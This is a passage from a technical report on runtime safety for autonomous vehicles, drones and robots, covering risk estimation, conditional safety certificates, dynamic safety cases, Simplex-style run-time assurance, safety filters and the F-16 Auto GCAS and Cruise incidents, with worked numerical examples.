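The network is also meant to prevent double counting. Suppose schools are just closing, and this time of day is also eight times as common before hard braking as otherwise. Treating the two clues as independent would raise the probability of hard braking to 39%. But closing time matters mostly because it brings pedestrians to the kerb, and the camera has already detected one. If closing time makes hard braking only 1.5 times as likely once the pedestrian has been detected, the correct probability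 is 11%.

Engineers can write such a network from expert knowledge or learn its probabilities from data. The framework has an open-source implementation, and its developers demonstrated it in a driving simulator by estimating the risk that the car ahead would brake. Schneider and colleagues report that it has since been applied to a logistics system, but they give no figures for the accuracy of its estimates.

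### Adding the severity of the crash

A 2% chance of hitting a driver's door is a greater risk than a 2% chance of scraping a bumper, because the collision would be more severe. ReSonAte assigns each consequence a fixed severity class, and Hartsell and colleagues left estimating severity during operation to future work. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as *expected severity*, the sum of each possible collision's severity multiplied by its probability.

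Their method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles, for example one each for the front, middle and rear. Because the other vehicle's position, direction and speed are uncertain, the software calculates the probability that each circle on one vehicle touches each circle on the other. Each pair of circles also has a severity, which is based on the vehicles' masses and speeds and multiplied by a weight. The researchers set the weight to 20 for a front hitting the middle of a side, 5 for two fronts and 1 for everything else. The circles cover slightly more area than the vehicles, so the method never underestimates the probability of a collision as long as the assumptions about the errors hold.

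One estimate took 0.26 milliseconds with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 milliseconds with three. The severity calculation took less than 0.01 milliseconds of that, so a planner that already computes collision probabilities can add severity with almost no extra computation time.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the method on five calculated crashes. A car hitting the driver's door produced a higher peak risk than one hitting the front or rear of the side, as the weights were designed to ensure. The severity formula is crude. For a car at 15 metres per second meeting one at 5, it gives 15² + 5² = 250 for a head-on crash and 15² − 5² = 200 for a rear-end crash before weighting, a ratio of five to four. If the cars stick together, basic mechanics makes the energy that damages them proportional to the square of their closing speed, which is 20² = 400 head-on and 10² = 100 from behind, a ratio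 of four to one. The framework accepts other severity functions, and a real vehicle would need one fitted to injury data.

### A continuous score for robots

A robot waiter faces dangers that have little to do with the speed of a crash, such as a pan of boiling water. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, score each object or person for four kinds of risk: kinetic (heavy or fast), potential (something that could fall, or a hole), contact (sharp edges) and thermal (steam, smoke or flames). Each score is the severity multiplied by an *interaction* score for how close the object will come to the robot's route, both between 0 and 1. The total is

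φ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

With scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, φ is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75. A higher φ makes the safety filter steer the robot more strongly away from the object.

If the robot has no usable evidence for one of the factors, it assumes a value of 0.25. This is a sensible precaution, but an object with no evidence for any of the four factors then scores 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. That is nearly as high as the average for sharp objects in a test on photographs, which was 0.71, while blunt objects averaged 0.58.

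In simulation, the robot went around a shallow hole that an older controller drove into, and kept farther away from a person carrying a steaming pot. Speed had surprisingly little effect on the score. Passing an obstacle at 0.8 metres per second instead of 0.2 gave the robot 16 times as much kinetic energy relative to the obstacle, but raised the average score only from 0.449 to 0.463. The simulated robot detected steam by comparing the camera image with a steam-free image of the same scene, which a robot in a working restaurant wouldn't have.

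The researchers set the weights and reference values by hand. The robot can use φ to decide which of two objects to avoid more, but φ isn't a probability, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of harm.

### Where the probabilities come from

Probabilities estimated in a simulator are accurate only if the simulator is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car. Suppose a simulator predicts one driving program's accident rate perfectly. A new version might occasionally make an odd movement that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react as real ones would, the prediction for the new version will be wrong, even though nobody has changed the simulator. The same problem arises when a car changes how it drives in response to a risk estimate, because engineers estimated the probabilities from how the car drove before.

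The other weak point is ReSonAte's assumption that its barriers have no common causes of failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that shared causes can make redundant parts much less effective, and that even the quality of vehicle tracking and the severity of injuries can be linked. Suppose two barriers each fail 50% of the time in heavy rain and 1% of the time otherwise, and it rains heavily 10% of the time. Each fails 5.9% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives a 0.35% chance that both fail. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, and nearly all of these double failures occur in heavy rain.

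ReSonAte avoids this error for rain because its state includes rain. The error remains for any shared cause that the state omits, such as a software update that slows both barriers.

### How perception errors enter the estimate

All these methods depend on information about the vehicle's surroundings. RSS takes the distance to the car ahead as given, and ReSonAte takes the weather as given. Tolksdorf and colleagues allow for errors in the other vehicle's position, direction and speed, but assume that these errors are independent, are normally distributed, and don't affect the car's knowledge of its own movements. The errors would not be independent if the tracking system locked on to the wrong vehicle, because all three would occur together.

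When the state is uncertain, the software can average the collision rate over the possible states. If there is a 70% chance of the conditions in the left-hand column of the invented example and a 30% chance of those in the right-hand column, the collision rate is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.075 per minute. ReSonAte's published equations for this case average the rate of unsafe approaches and the failure rate of the emergency brakes separately, then multiply the two averages. The result, 0.066, is too low because the same bad conditions raise both rates.

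Averaging helps only with uncertainty that the vehicle has estimated. If the person detector misses a pedestrian but reports high confidence, the risk estimate will be low despite the danger, unless a perception monitor catches the error.

### Checking a risk figure when accidents are rare

A risk estimate is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, when the estimate is 0.1 collisions per minute, about one collision should occur in every ten such minutes. Hartsell and colleagues could check this because their simulated car crashed nearly once a minute.

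Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. A self-driving car with the same rate would have a 37% chance of completing a million hours, or some 30 million miles, without a fatal accident, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the car is safer than a human driver. They suggest that society will expect a rate a thousand times lower, which would take about 30 billion miles to test, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

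Calibration is even harder, because the estimates have to be right in each kind of situation, not just on average. Suppose a monitor marks 1% of driving hours as having a risk of one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. Engineers would need a million marked hours to expect even ten such accidents. That would take 100 million hours of driving in total, or three billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour.

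An alternative is to count near misses, which are far more common than accidents. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that counting only accidents overlooks critical situations that happened to end well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that the link between near misses and accidents probably breaks down in the rare, difficult cases. Near misses can therefore show that a monitor ranks everyday situations sensibly, but they can't confirm its absolute risk estimates. A sensible ranking may be all that a car needs to choose between two lanes, but a car that has to stop whenever its risk exceeds a fixed limit depends on the absolute estimate.

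### When the model leaves out what matters

Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes a car that uses RSS to follow another at a safe distance on a motorway. The car ahead swerves into the next lane at the last moment, revealing a broken-down truck. With the distances calculated above, the follower might be 41 metres behind at 25 metres per second. If the car ahead is 5 metres long and swerves 10 metres before the truck, the truck is 56 metres from the follower when it appears. The formula requires 72 metres for a stationary obstacle, so the follower is too close to the truck even though it kept the correct distance from the car ahead. RSS has a general rule about limited visibility, but its formula for following distance doesn't account for what the car ahead may block from view.

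In Wolf's other example, an off-road vehicle is climbing a slope when it detects an obstacle. It brakes to avoid a collision, loses grip, starts to slide and may roll over. An expert driver might accept the collision and deal with the damage on level ground. A model that rates only collision risk will always rate braking as the safer choice.

Wolf argues that any list of situations engineers write will always be incomplete, even if they add trucks behind cars and loose slopes. The same is true of the factors in a Bayesian network, the method Wolf's colleagues at Fraunhofer favour, and Schneider and colleagues list choosing the relevant factors among the unsolved problems. Adler writes in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* that it is still unclear how to assure that a system will always understand its situation well enough to manage every risk.

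Making caution the default is a partial defence. Koopman and colleagues surround their well-studied regions with defensive ones, where the car slows or stops because conditions have left the ODD. The robot's value of 0.25 for missing evidence serves the same purpose. Both methods depend on the system detecting that something is unfamiliar, but in Wolf's motorway example every observed quantity was normal until the truck came into view.

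## Tracking what the system can still guarantee

Dynamic capability assessment tracks which safety guarantees a system can currently give. A risk estimate can show that a road is dangerous, but a car also needs a way to determine what it can still do about the danger. The guarantees can change because of conditions inside the system, such as worn brakes or a failed sensor, or outside it, such as rain or an unfamiliar partner.

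The best-known method uses *conditional safety certificates*, or ConSerts, which Schneider and Trapp described in a 2013 journal article. A ConSert lists several guarantees, from best to worst, and the conditions under which each holds, whereas an ordinary certificate covers only the claim that a machine is safe.

### How a conditional certificate works

Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a guide for practitioners, derives the certificate from an ordinary safety case:

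1. *Find the open ends.* Engineers build the argument in the usual way. Where it depends on another machine, it stops at a phrase such as "if another system provides a service with the following properties".
2. *Turn them into conditions.* A requirement on another machine becomes a *demand*. Anything else that engineers can establish only in operation becomes *runtime evidence*, such as a sensor reading or a safety engineer's approval of the installation.
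3. *Write the formulas.* Each guarantee gets a formula that combines its conditions with "and" and "or".
4. *Certify.* Safety experts or an independent body check the argument behind every guarantee.
5. *Match the partners.* When machines connect, software checks that each demand has a guarantee of the same kind that could satisfy it.
6. *Evaluate.* During operation, each machine repeatedly evaluates its formulas and sends the results to the machines that depend on it. The last result is that of the machine in charge.

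### The tractor and the baler

*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) applies this to a baler that takes over a tractor's speed and steering. The baler drives the tractor along a row of cut grass, stops it when a bale is full and ejects the bale. The driver then restarts the process. An optional scanner on the front of the tractor measures where the row lies and how much grass is coming. When the paper appeared, such products worked only for particular pairs of machines the manufacturers had analysed together.

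One hazard is that the stationary tractor starts moving by itself. ISO 25119, the safety standard for farm machinery, sets levels for how rigorously engineers must guard against such a failure. In the example, the tractor needs level d near houses, where bystanders are more likely, and only the less strict level c elsewhere.

Here is a simplified certificate for the baler, with invented speeds. It has four inputs:

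- D: the tractor guarantees level d against starting by itself
- C: the tractor guarantees at least level c (always true if D is true)
- R: satellite positioning and a map show that the field is away from houses
- S: the scanner guarantees the position of the row

Let T = D ∨ (C ∧ R), which means that the tractor is reliable enough for this field. The guarantees are then:

- T ∧ S: the baler steers and drives at up to 15 km/h
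- T: the driver steers, and the baler controls the speed up to 8 km/h
- no conditions: the driver controls the tractor

The baler uses the best guarantee whose formula is true:

| Situation | D | C | R | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-d tractor near houses | True | True | False | True | 15 km/h |
| The same, but the scanner fails | True | True | False | False | 8 km/h |
| Level-c tractor in a remote field | False | True | True | True | 15 km/h |
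| The same, but the position signal is lost | False | True | False | True | Driver in control |

Losing the scanner lowers the permitted speed but doesn't end automatic operation. A baler designed for the worst case would have to assume a level-c tractor near houses, so the driver would always be in control.

In the last row, the field is still remote, but the baler can no longer confirm that. The code in Fraunhofer's guide treats an unknown value as false, which is safe but makes the baler less useful. A wrong map would be worse, because it could let a level-c tractor work next to a playground. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues note that the location check must itself be safe, and assume in their example that engineers can make it so.

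### Guarantees with numbers

A demand can also be a quantity. In the guide's main example, a robot arm picks parts out of boxes while a person works nearby. The robot needs longer to stop at higher speeds, so for each speed its certificate demands a minimum time before anyone could reach it. A laser scanner watches a zone around the robot and guarantees that time:

t = (Z − Z₀) / 1.6

Z is the depth of the zone in metres, and 1.6 metres per second is the assumed speed of a person. Z₀ is the distance a person moves before the scanner responds, plus allowances for measurement error and for an arm reaching in undetected.

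Suppose the scanner responds in 0.115 seconds and the allowances total 1.2 metres, so Z₀ is 1.38 metres. A 2.5-metre zone then guarantees 0.70 seconds for stopping. If the robot needs 0.9 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.5 seconds from reduced speed, it may run only at reduced speed. A 3-metre zone would guarantee 1.01 seconds and permit full speed.

Engineers must also subtract delays in the network and in the certificate software. The software takes a majority vote over recent readings so that one false reading doesn't change the guarantee. If it votes over three readings and receives ten per second, it withdraws the guarantee only after two readings show a person, which adds another 0.1 seconds. The 3-metre zone then leaves 0.91 seconds, barely enough for full speed even if the network adds no delay.

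### Why safe machines can form an unsafe pair

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies the certificates to two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the first truck, and software controls the speed of the second. The main hazard is too short a gap between them, and assessing it requires examining both trucks.

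If both trucks travel at 80 km/h and brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds without accelerating, the RSS formula gives a safe gap of 4.4 metres. If better brakes let the leader slow at 8 metres per second squared, the leader becomes safer on its own, but the follower now needs a gap of 14.7 metres. Rain can also lengthen the required gap by making the road slippery or slowing the radio link between the trucks.

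Somebody therefore has to analyse the combination. In the design by Schneider and colleagues, one system leads each cooperation and is responsible for its safety. For baling, they assume manufacturers have agreed to give this role to the maker of the baling application, whose engineers analyse the hazards of the whole group. The engineers need to write demands only for the machines the baler uses directly, because the guarantees of those machines already account for any partners those machines rely on.

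### What the certificate leaves open

Before release, engineers fix the guarantees, the formulas and the evidence behind them. They leave open which machines will connect and which conditions will be true. The software can be small because it doesn't have to construct a safety argument. Fraunhofer's tool generates about 150 lines of code plus ten for each element of the certificate, so a certificate with 20 elements comes to about 350 lines, which a person can review.

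However, the certificate covers only the variants its authors foresaw. If a new tractor offers none of the guarantees that the baler requires, the software will detect the mismatch and refuse the combination or fall back to the default. But suppose the field is a wet slope where the tractor can't stop within its usual distance, and nobody included slopes in the formulas. Every listed condition is still true, so the baler drives at 15 km/h and nothing triggers the default guarantee.

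The method also depends on manufacturers using the same definitions. If two companies measure "stopping time" from different moments, a guarantee could appear to meet a demand when it doesn't. Fraunhofer IESE envisages standards organisations maintaining a shared vocabulary. The baler paper described ConSerts as not yet mature, and both it and the robot guide offer worked examples rather than long-term service records. The examples show that engineers can write and evaluate such certificates, but not how often the certified conditions are incomplete.

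### Revising the safety case

The wet-slope problem might come to light only after several tractors had slid and someone had compared the reports. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed the *dynamic safety case*, which engineers keep revising as evidence arrives from operation. This is much slower than checking a certificate:

| | Capability check | Revision of the safety case |
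|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Current readings and partners' guarantees | Records from many machines or missions |
| Decision | Formulas written in advance | Usually people, with help from software |
| Time needed | Milliseconds | Days or months, and years for rare events |
| What can change | The guarantee in force | The claims, guarantees and formulas themselves |

Fraunhofer IESE tested its certificate software on a small 64-megahertz processor, on which even a check that took 10,000 processor cycles would last only 0.16 milliseconds. By contrast, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an example target of at most one aircraft leaving the side of the runway per million taxi operations. A fleet with 500 taxi operations a day would need five and a half years to reach a million.

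They are mainly concerned with *practical drift*, the gradual loss of safety margins through small changes that each seem harmless. In their example, an aircraft taxis by itself along the centre line of a runway. To clear the runway sooner in good weather, its operators might let it stray further from the line. If nothing goes wrong, the operators may relax another limit, until the aircraft no longer operates as the safety case describes.

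Denney and Pai warn that trading safety against performance at runtime, as dynamic risk management does, may start such a drift. Conditional certificates partly address this risk because experts approve every level of performance in advance. The warning still applies if a manufacturer keeps adding more permissive levels on the grounds that the existing ones have caused no accidents.

### Putting numbers on field evidence

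*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), gives a simple rule for updating the probability of an event. If engineers saw m events in N test runs, they expect km/N events in the next k runs. They round this to the nearest whole number and keep the old estimate if they observe no more events than that. Otherwise, they add the new runs and events to the old totals and recalculate the probability.

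Suppose an aircraft strayed too far from the centre line in 20 of 10,000 simulated runs, a rate of 0.2%. Engineers would then expect two events in 1,000 real runs. If they see six, the new estimate is 26/11,000, or 0.24%, although the rate in operation was 0.6%. The many simulated runs outweigh the real ones, which is a serious weakness if the simulator was wrong. The rule also reacts to chance variation, since about a third of all sets of 1,000 runs will contain three or more events even if the true rate is still 0.2%.

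The engineers then recalculate the probability of an accident. If it has risen but is still below the approved limit, they can improve the weak protection or accept the risk. If it is above the limit, operation should stop, according to the slides.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, make the update react faster to bad news. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r good observations and s bad ones, these are:

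- belief = r/(r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

One example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106. These results give a belief of 95.6% in the claim that it performs well enough. During operation, a monitor examines ten images at a time and counts an image as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. If three of ten images were violations, adding them to the test results would lower belief only to 95.5%. The method therefore adds a penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief.

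In a simulated drive, belief fell quickly after violations and recovered slowly. This is useful for an alarm, but because of the penalty, engineers can't read the belief as an ordinary estimate of the detector's success rate. The simulator also supplied the position of every cone, information a car on a real road wouldn't have.

### A model to compute with or a document to read

Specialists at an April 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany disagreed about whether software should use the safety argument in its calculations at all (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*).

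Some researchers treat the argument as a model, with rules that derive each claim's status from the claims beneath it. Manufacturers of autonomous systems release new versions quickly, and reviewing a whole safety case by hand is slow and expensive. Software could show which claims a change affects and keep their status up to date. The slides by Denney and colleagues include an example in which claims turn green, orange or red. Under a strict rule, one red subclaim makes the claim above it red, while a permissive rule keeps that claim from turning red if at least one subclaim is green.

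The other camp sees a safety case mainly as a way for people to communicate. It combines many technical documents into an account that supports a decision, and its form depends on whether the reader is an engineer, a certifier or someone outside the company. On this view, calculations belong in separate analyses, which the safety case can cite as evidence.

The second camp has a good point about numbers, because a calculated confidence can change with the layout of the argument even when the machine stays the same. Suppose software multiplies the confidence in each subclaim. An argument with two subclaims at 99% scores 98%, but if its author divides the same evidence among ten subclaims and rates each at 99%, it scores 90%. Calculation is more convincing as a way to find claims that need attention, and Denney and colleagues themselves write that "the goal is insight, not numbers". Herd and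 colleagues expect that regulators may prefer periodic summaries and a record of decisions to a live stream of results.

Methods for updating confidence also don't directly automate rewriting an argument that has become wrong, as *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) points out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that advanced AI systems that change often face too much incoming evidence and a lack of common standards for handling it.

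*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) states that a vehicle's safety argument must never be invalid while the vehicle is in service, so engineers should revise it before the risk becomes unreasonable. That is difficult when the evidence takes months to collect and every baler in the field continues to use the old formulas in the meantime. A manufacturer could add the condition "this certificate has not been withdrawn" and switch the balers to their default guarantee by radio while its engineers revised the argument. But if the condition counts as false whenever the signal is missing, a baler in a valley without reception would also lose its automatic functions.

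## Responding to an alarm

An alarm makes a drone safer only if it changes what the drone does. The response can range from handing control to a different program to slightly reducing acceleration. In either case, a safe action must still be available when the alarm comes, and the drone must have time to carry it out.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The usual starting point is still Simplex, the 1995 design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one that nobody can fully verify. Musau and colleagues repeat a comparison with a driving instructor's car, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in, using a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The difficulty is to keep the system safe while leaving the complex controller in charge as much as possible, since the simple one could ensure safety by running all the time.

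ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, turns this design into a standard for aircraft under the name *run-time assurance*. Its architecture has these parts:

- The *complex function* is the part that engineers can't certify in the usual way, such as a neural network or a commercial product without available source code.
- The *input manager* checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it.
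- The *safety monitor* looks for misbehaviour and decides when to switch.
- The *switch* passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function.
- The *recovery function* keeps the aircraft in a safe state. There may be several.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this edition in *ASTM F3269*, written when the edition was still a draft. The trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function's task would require. If a failure of that task could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the strictest level. In return, the manufacturer can improve the complex function after certification with much less new paperwork.

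Engineers also have to check coverage, meaning that every condition in which the complex function will operate has a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

### Where to put the switching boundary

A drone flying at 12 metres per second towards a wall two metres away hasn't hit it yet, but can't avoid hitting it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller *safe set*, from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. The monitor has to switch to a backup controller before the drone leaves the safe set.

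For a drone flying straight at a wall, the safe set follows from the braking distance. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking rate, the drone can stop in time if

h = 2bd − v² ≥ 0

At 12 metres per second and a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, h reaches zero 18 metres from the wall.

Few real vehicles have such a simple formula. Their software can instead simulate the recovery as they move, repeating these steps many times a second:

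1. Predict where the vehicle will be if it carries out the complex function's next command.
2. Simulate the recovery manoeuvre from that point.
3. Accept the command if the simulated vehicle avoids every obstacle and ends in a state where it can remain safely. Otherwise, start the recovery now.

The vehicle takes a step only if it already has a way to recover from wherever the step leads. A car can end its recovery by stopping in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft by circling, and a spacecraft by entering a safe orbit.

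Simulating the recovery during operation works well with new obstacles, but errors in the model grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre. Engineers can allow for these errors with reachability analysis or a buffer similar to SMOF's warning margins.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the recovery controller can be complex, even a neural network, provided that trusted software checks each escape route it proposes. If the controller fails to find a new route, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check.

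### A timing budget

The 18 metres assume that braking starts instantly. Here is a more realistic budget for the same drone, with invented delays:

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: three distance readings in a row, at ten per second | 0.30 s | 3.6 m |
| Decision: evaluate the readings and switch | 0.05 s | 0.6 m |
| Actuation: tilt the drone and change the motor speeds | 0.25 s | 3.0 m |
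| Manoeuvre: brake to a standstill | 3.00 s | 18.0 m |
| Total | 3.60 s | 25.2 m |

At a constant 12 metres per second, the drone would hit a wall 25.2 metres away after 2.1 seconds. It can still stop in time with a recovery that takes 3.6 seconds, because it slows down during the last 3 seconds. While braking, it covers only the distance it would fly in 1.5 seconds at its original speed. The time to collision therefore has to be at least 2.1 seconds, with 0.6 seconds for delays and 1.5 seconds for braking.

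Even this is too optimistic if the complex function is at fault, because the function may keep accelerating the drone until the switch takes effect. At 3 metres per second squared, the drone would reach 13.8 metres per second during the delays and need a total of 31.5 metres to stop. If its sensors can't detect a wall from that far away, it has to fly more slowly.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

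In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude, and the instructor, in another aircraft, called "two recover" three times over the radio. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

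This is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the complex function. The software continuously predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. The recovery begins when the predicted path meets the terrain plus a buffer, and ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The designers had to make sure the system didn't take over too early. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 900 feet per second, about the average descent rate in the Arizona dive, an aircraft descends 1,350 feet in that time.

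The system's design priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. For example, it must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. One pilot said during development that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off, and they would then lose its protection.

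The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a good record. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures in a speech that the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il covered on 2 December 2026 in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*. These figures count only successes, so they don't show how often the system failed to prevent a crash.

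### Changing the command as little as possible

A Simplex switch lets a drone fly at full speed up to the boundary and then brakes as hard as it can. Braking this hard is uncomfortable in a passenger vehicle and wears out the machinery. A *safety filter* intervenes earlier and more gently. At every step, it picks, from the commands that keep the system in the safe set, the one closest to what the complex function requested.

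The filter needs a rule for which commands qualify. The usual one is the *control-barrier condition*:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here h is the safety measure from before, dh/dt is its rate of change, and γ is a positive number engineers choose. The condition allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

For the drone and the wall, the distance d falls at the rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate u, the commanded acceleration. This gives dh/dt = −2v(b + u), and the condition becomes

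u ≤ γh/(2v) − b

Suppose γ is 1 per second and the complex function asks for an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The next table shows what the filter would do at various distances, with the drone flying at 12 metres per second each time:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 m | 144 | 2 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 30 m | 96 | 0 | 0 |
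| 24 m | 48 | −2 | −2 |
| 18 m | 0 | −4 | −4 (full braking) |

A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply. With γ at 2, the drone could hold its speed until it was 24 metres away.

Engineers also have to show that a permitted command always exists. In this example one does, because full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, as long as the drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If a tailwind reduced its braking to 3 metres per second squared just as h reached zero, the drone would hit the wall at 6 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that allow for such disturbances if engineers can state a maximum size for them.

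One filter in regular use is at the Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can run a program on a group of small robots over the internet. Checking every program by hand would take the staff too long, so the filter treats each one as a black box and changes its commands only as much as necessary to prevent collisions. The robots' motion is simple enough for engineers to calculate the safe set in advance, which is often impossible for more complicated machines.

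### Suppressing, delaying and inserting commands

Some controllers issue discrete commands such as "accelerate" or "brake", which may have no slightly weaker version to substitute. *Runtime enforcement* edits the sequence of commands instead. AgentSpec's rules for software agents do this when they block a tool call.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, June 2026) extends runtime enforcement to systems that combine discrete commands with continuous motion. Earlier enforcers of this kind could either edit commands only at fixed clock ticks or only delay them. The new one also predicts the motion between ticks and can insert a command at any moment.

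In their example, a faulty cruise control drives a car that must stay more than 10 metres behind another. The car ahead travels at a constant 50 km/h. The enforcer allows acceleration only when the gap is at least 100 metres, and it edits the commands as follows:

| Time | Command from the cruise control | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Accelerate | Delays it until 1.29 s, when the gap reaches 100 m |
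| 5.22 s | None | Inserts "cruise", because the gap has fallen to 100 m |
| 9.00 s | Accelerate | Suppresses it, because the gap is 79 m |
| 10.67 s | None | Inserts "decelerate" |

Without the enforcer, the gap eventually fell below 10 metres. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, which is negligible when commands come once a second.

Sarwar and colleagues also say that enforcement is possible only if every permitted state has at least one command that leads to another permitted state. Their algorithm requires a model simple enough for software to compute what happens next, which excludes many realistic vehicle models. The published test is one 15-second sequence and doesn't show what happens when the car ahead brakes.

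### Slowing down first

A system can respond to an alarm with less than a full recovery. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to find the centre line in camera images. Monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the line from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and motion sensors. The aircraft continues normally, slows down or halts, depending on where the monitors predict it would come to a stop.

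Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, which falls to a quarter when the speed is halved. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and for the uncertainty in the monitors' results to fall. The aircraft therefore makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard.

When a system has several monitors and recovery functions, their responses can conflict. For example, an aircraft may have to turn away from a mountain and also stay inside its geofence. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, give priority to the threat with the worst consequences, so the aircraft would avoid the mountain even if that meant crossing the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues note that a single system that considers all threats together might find a turn that satisfies both requirements, but would cost more to develop.

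### Handing over to a person

ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a learning autopilot backed up first by an automatic recovery function and then by the pilot, who can still disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

A warning works for a pilot who is alert and has time to respond. The Arizona student could not respond to the cockpit warnings or the radio, and only about four seconds passed between the instructor's first call and the automatic recovery. A conscious driver who isn't watching the road also needs time. If that driver needs eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, a car at 30 metres per second travels 240 metres in that time. A car that can detect obstacles only 150 metres ahead would reach them before the driver took over.

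A handover therefore suits problems that the system can predict well in advance, such as the end of a mapped road. The car still needs an automatic response in case nobody takes over. A remote operator also depends on a radio link and on what the vehicle's cameras show.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, moving about 20 feet (6 metres) and reaching 7 miles per hour (11 km/h) before its final stop. The California Department of Motor Vehicles described these events in its order of 24 October 2023 suspending Cruise's driverless permits.

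Cruise explained the cause in a recall report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in November 2023. The taxi's software had wrongly classified the accident as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software.

In this case, pulling over was more dangerous than staying where the taxi was, though it is often sensible because other drivers may run into a car standing in a lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

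Hobbs and colleagues describe an *interlock monitor*, which detects when a system could compute a recovery manoeuvre but must not carry it out, for instance because a robot is attached to another one. A similar rule could forbid a taxi to move after an impact until someone has established that nobody is under the car.

Ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault before the accident. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Vehicles seldom need their fallbacks, so engineers have to test them deliberately, including in combinations of events that seem far-fetched.

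### When a safe fallback exists

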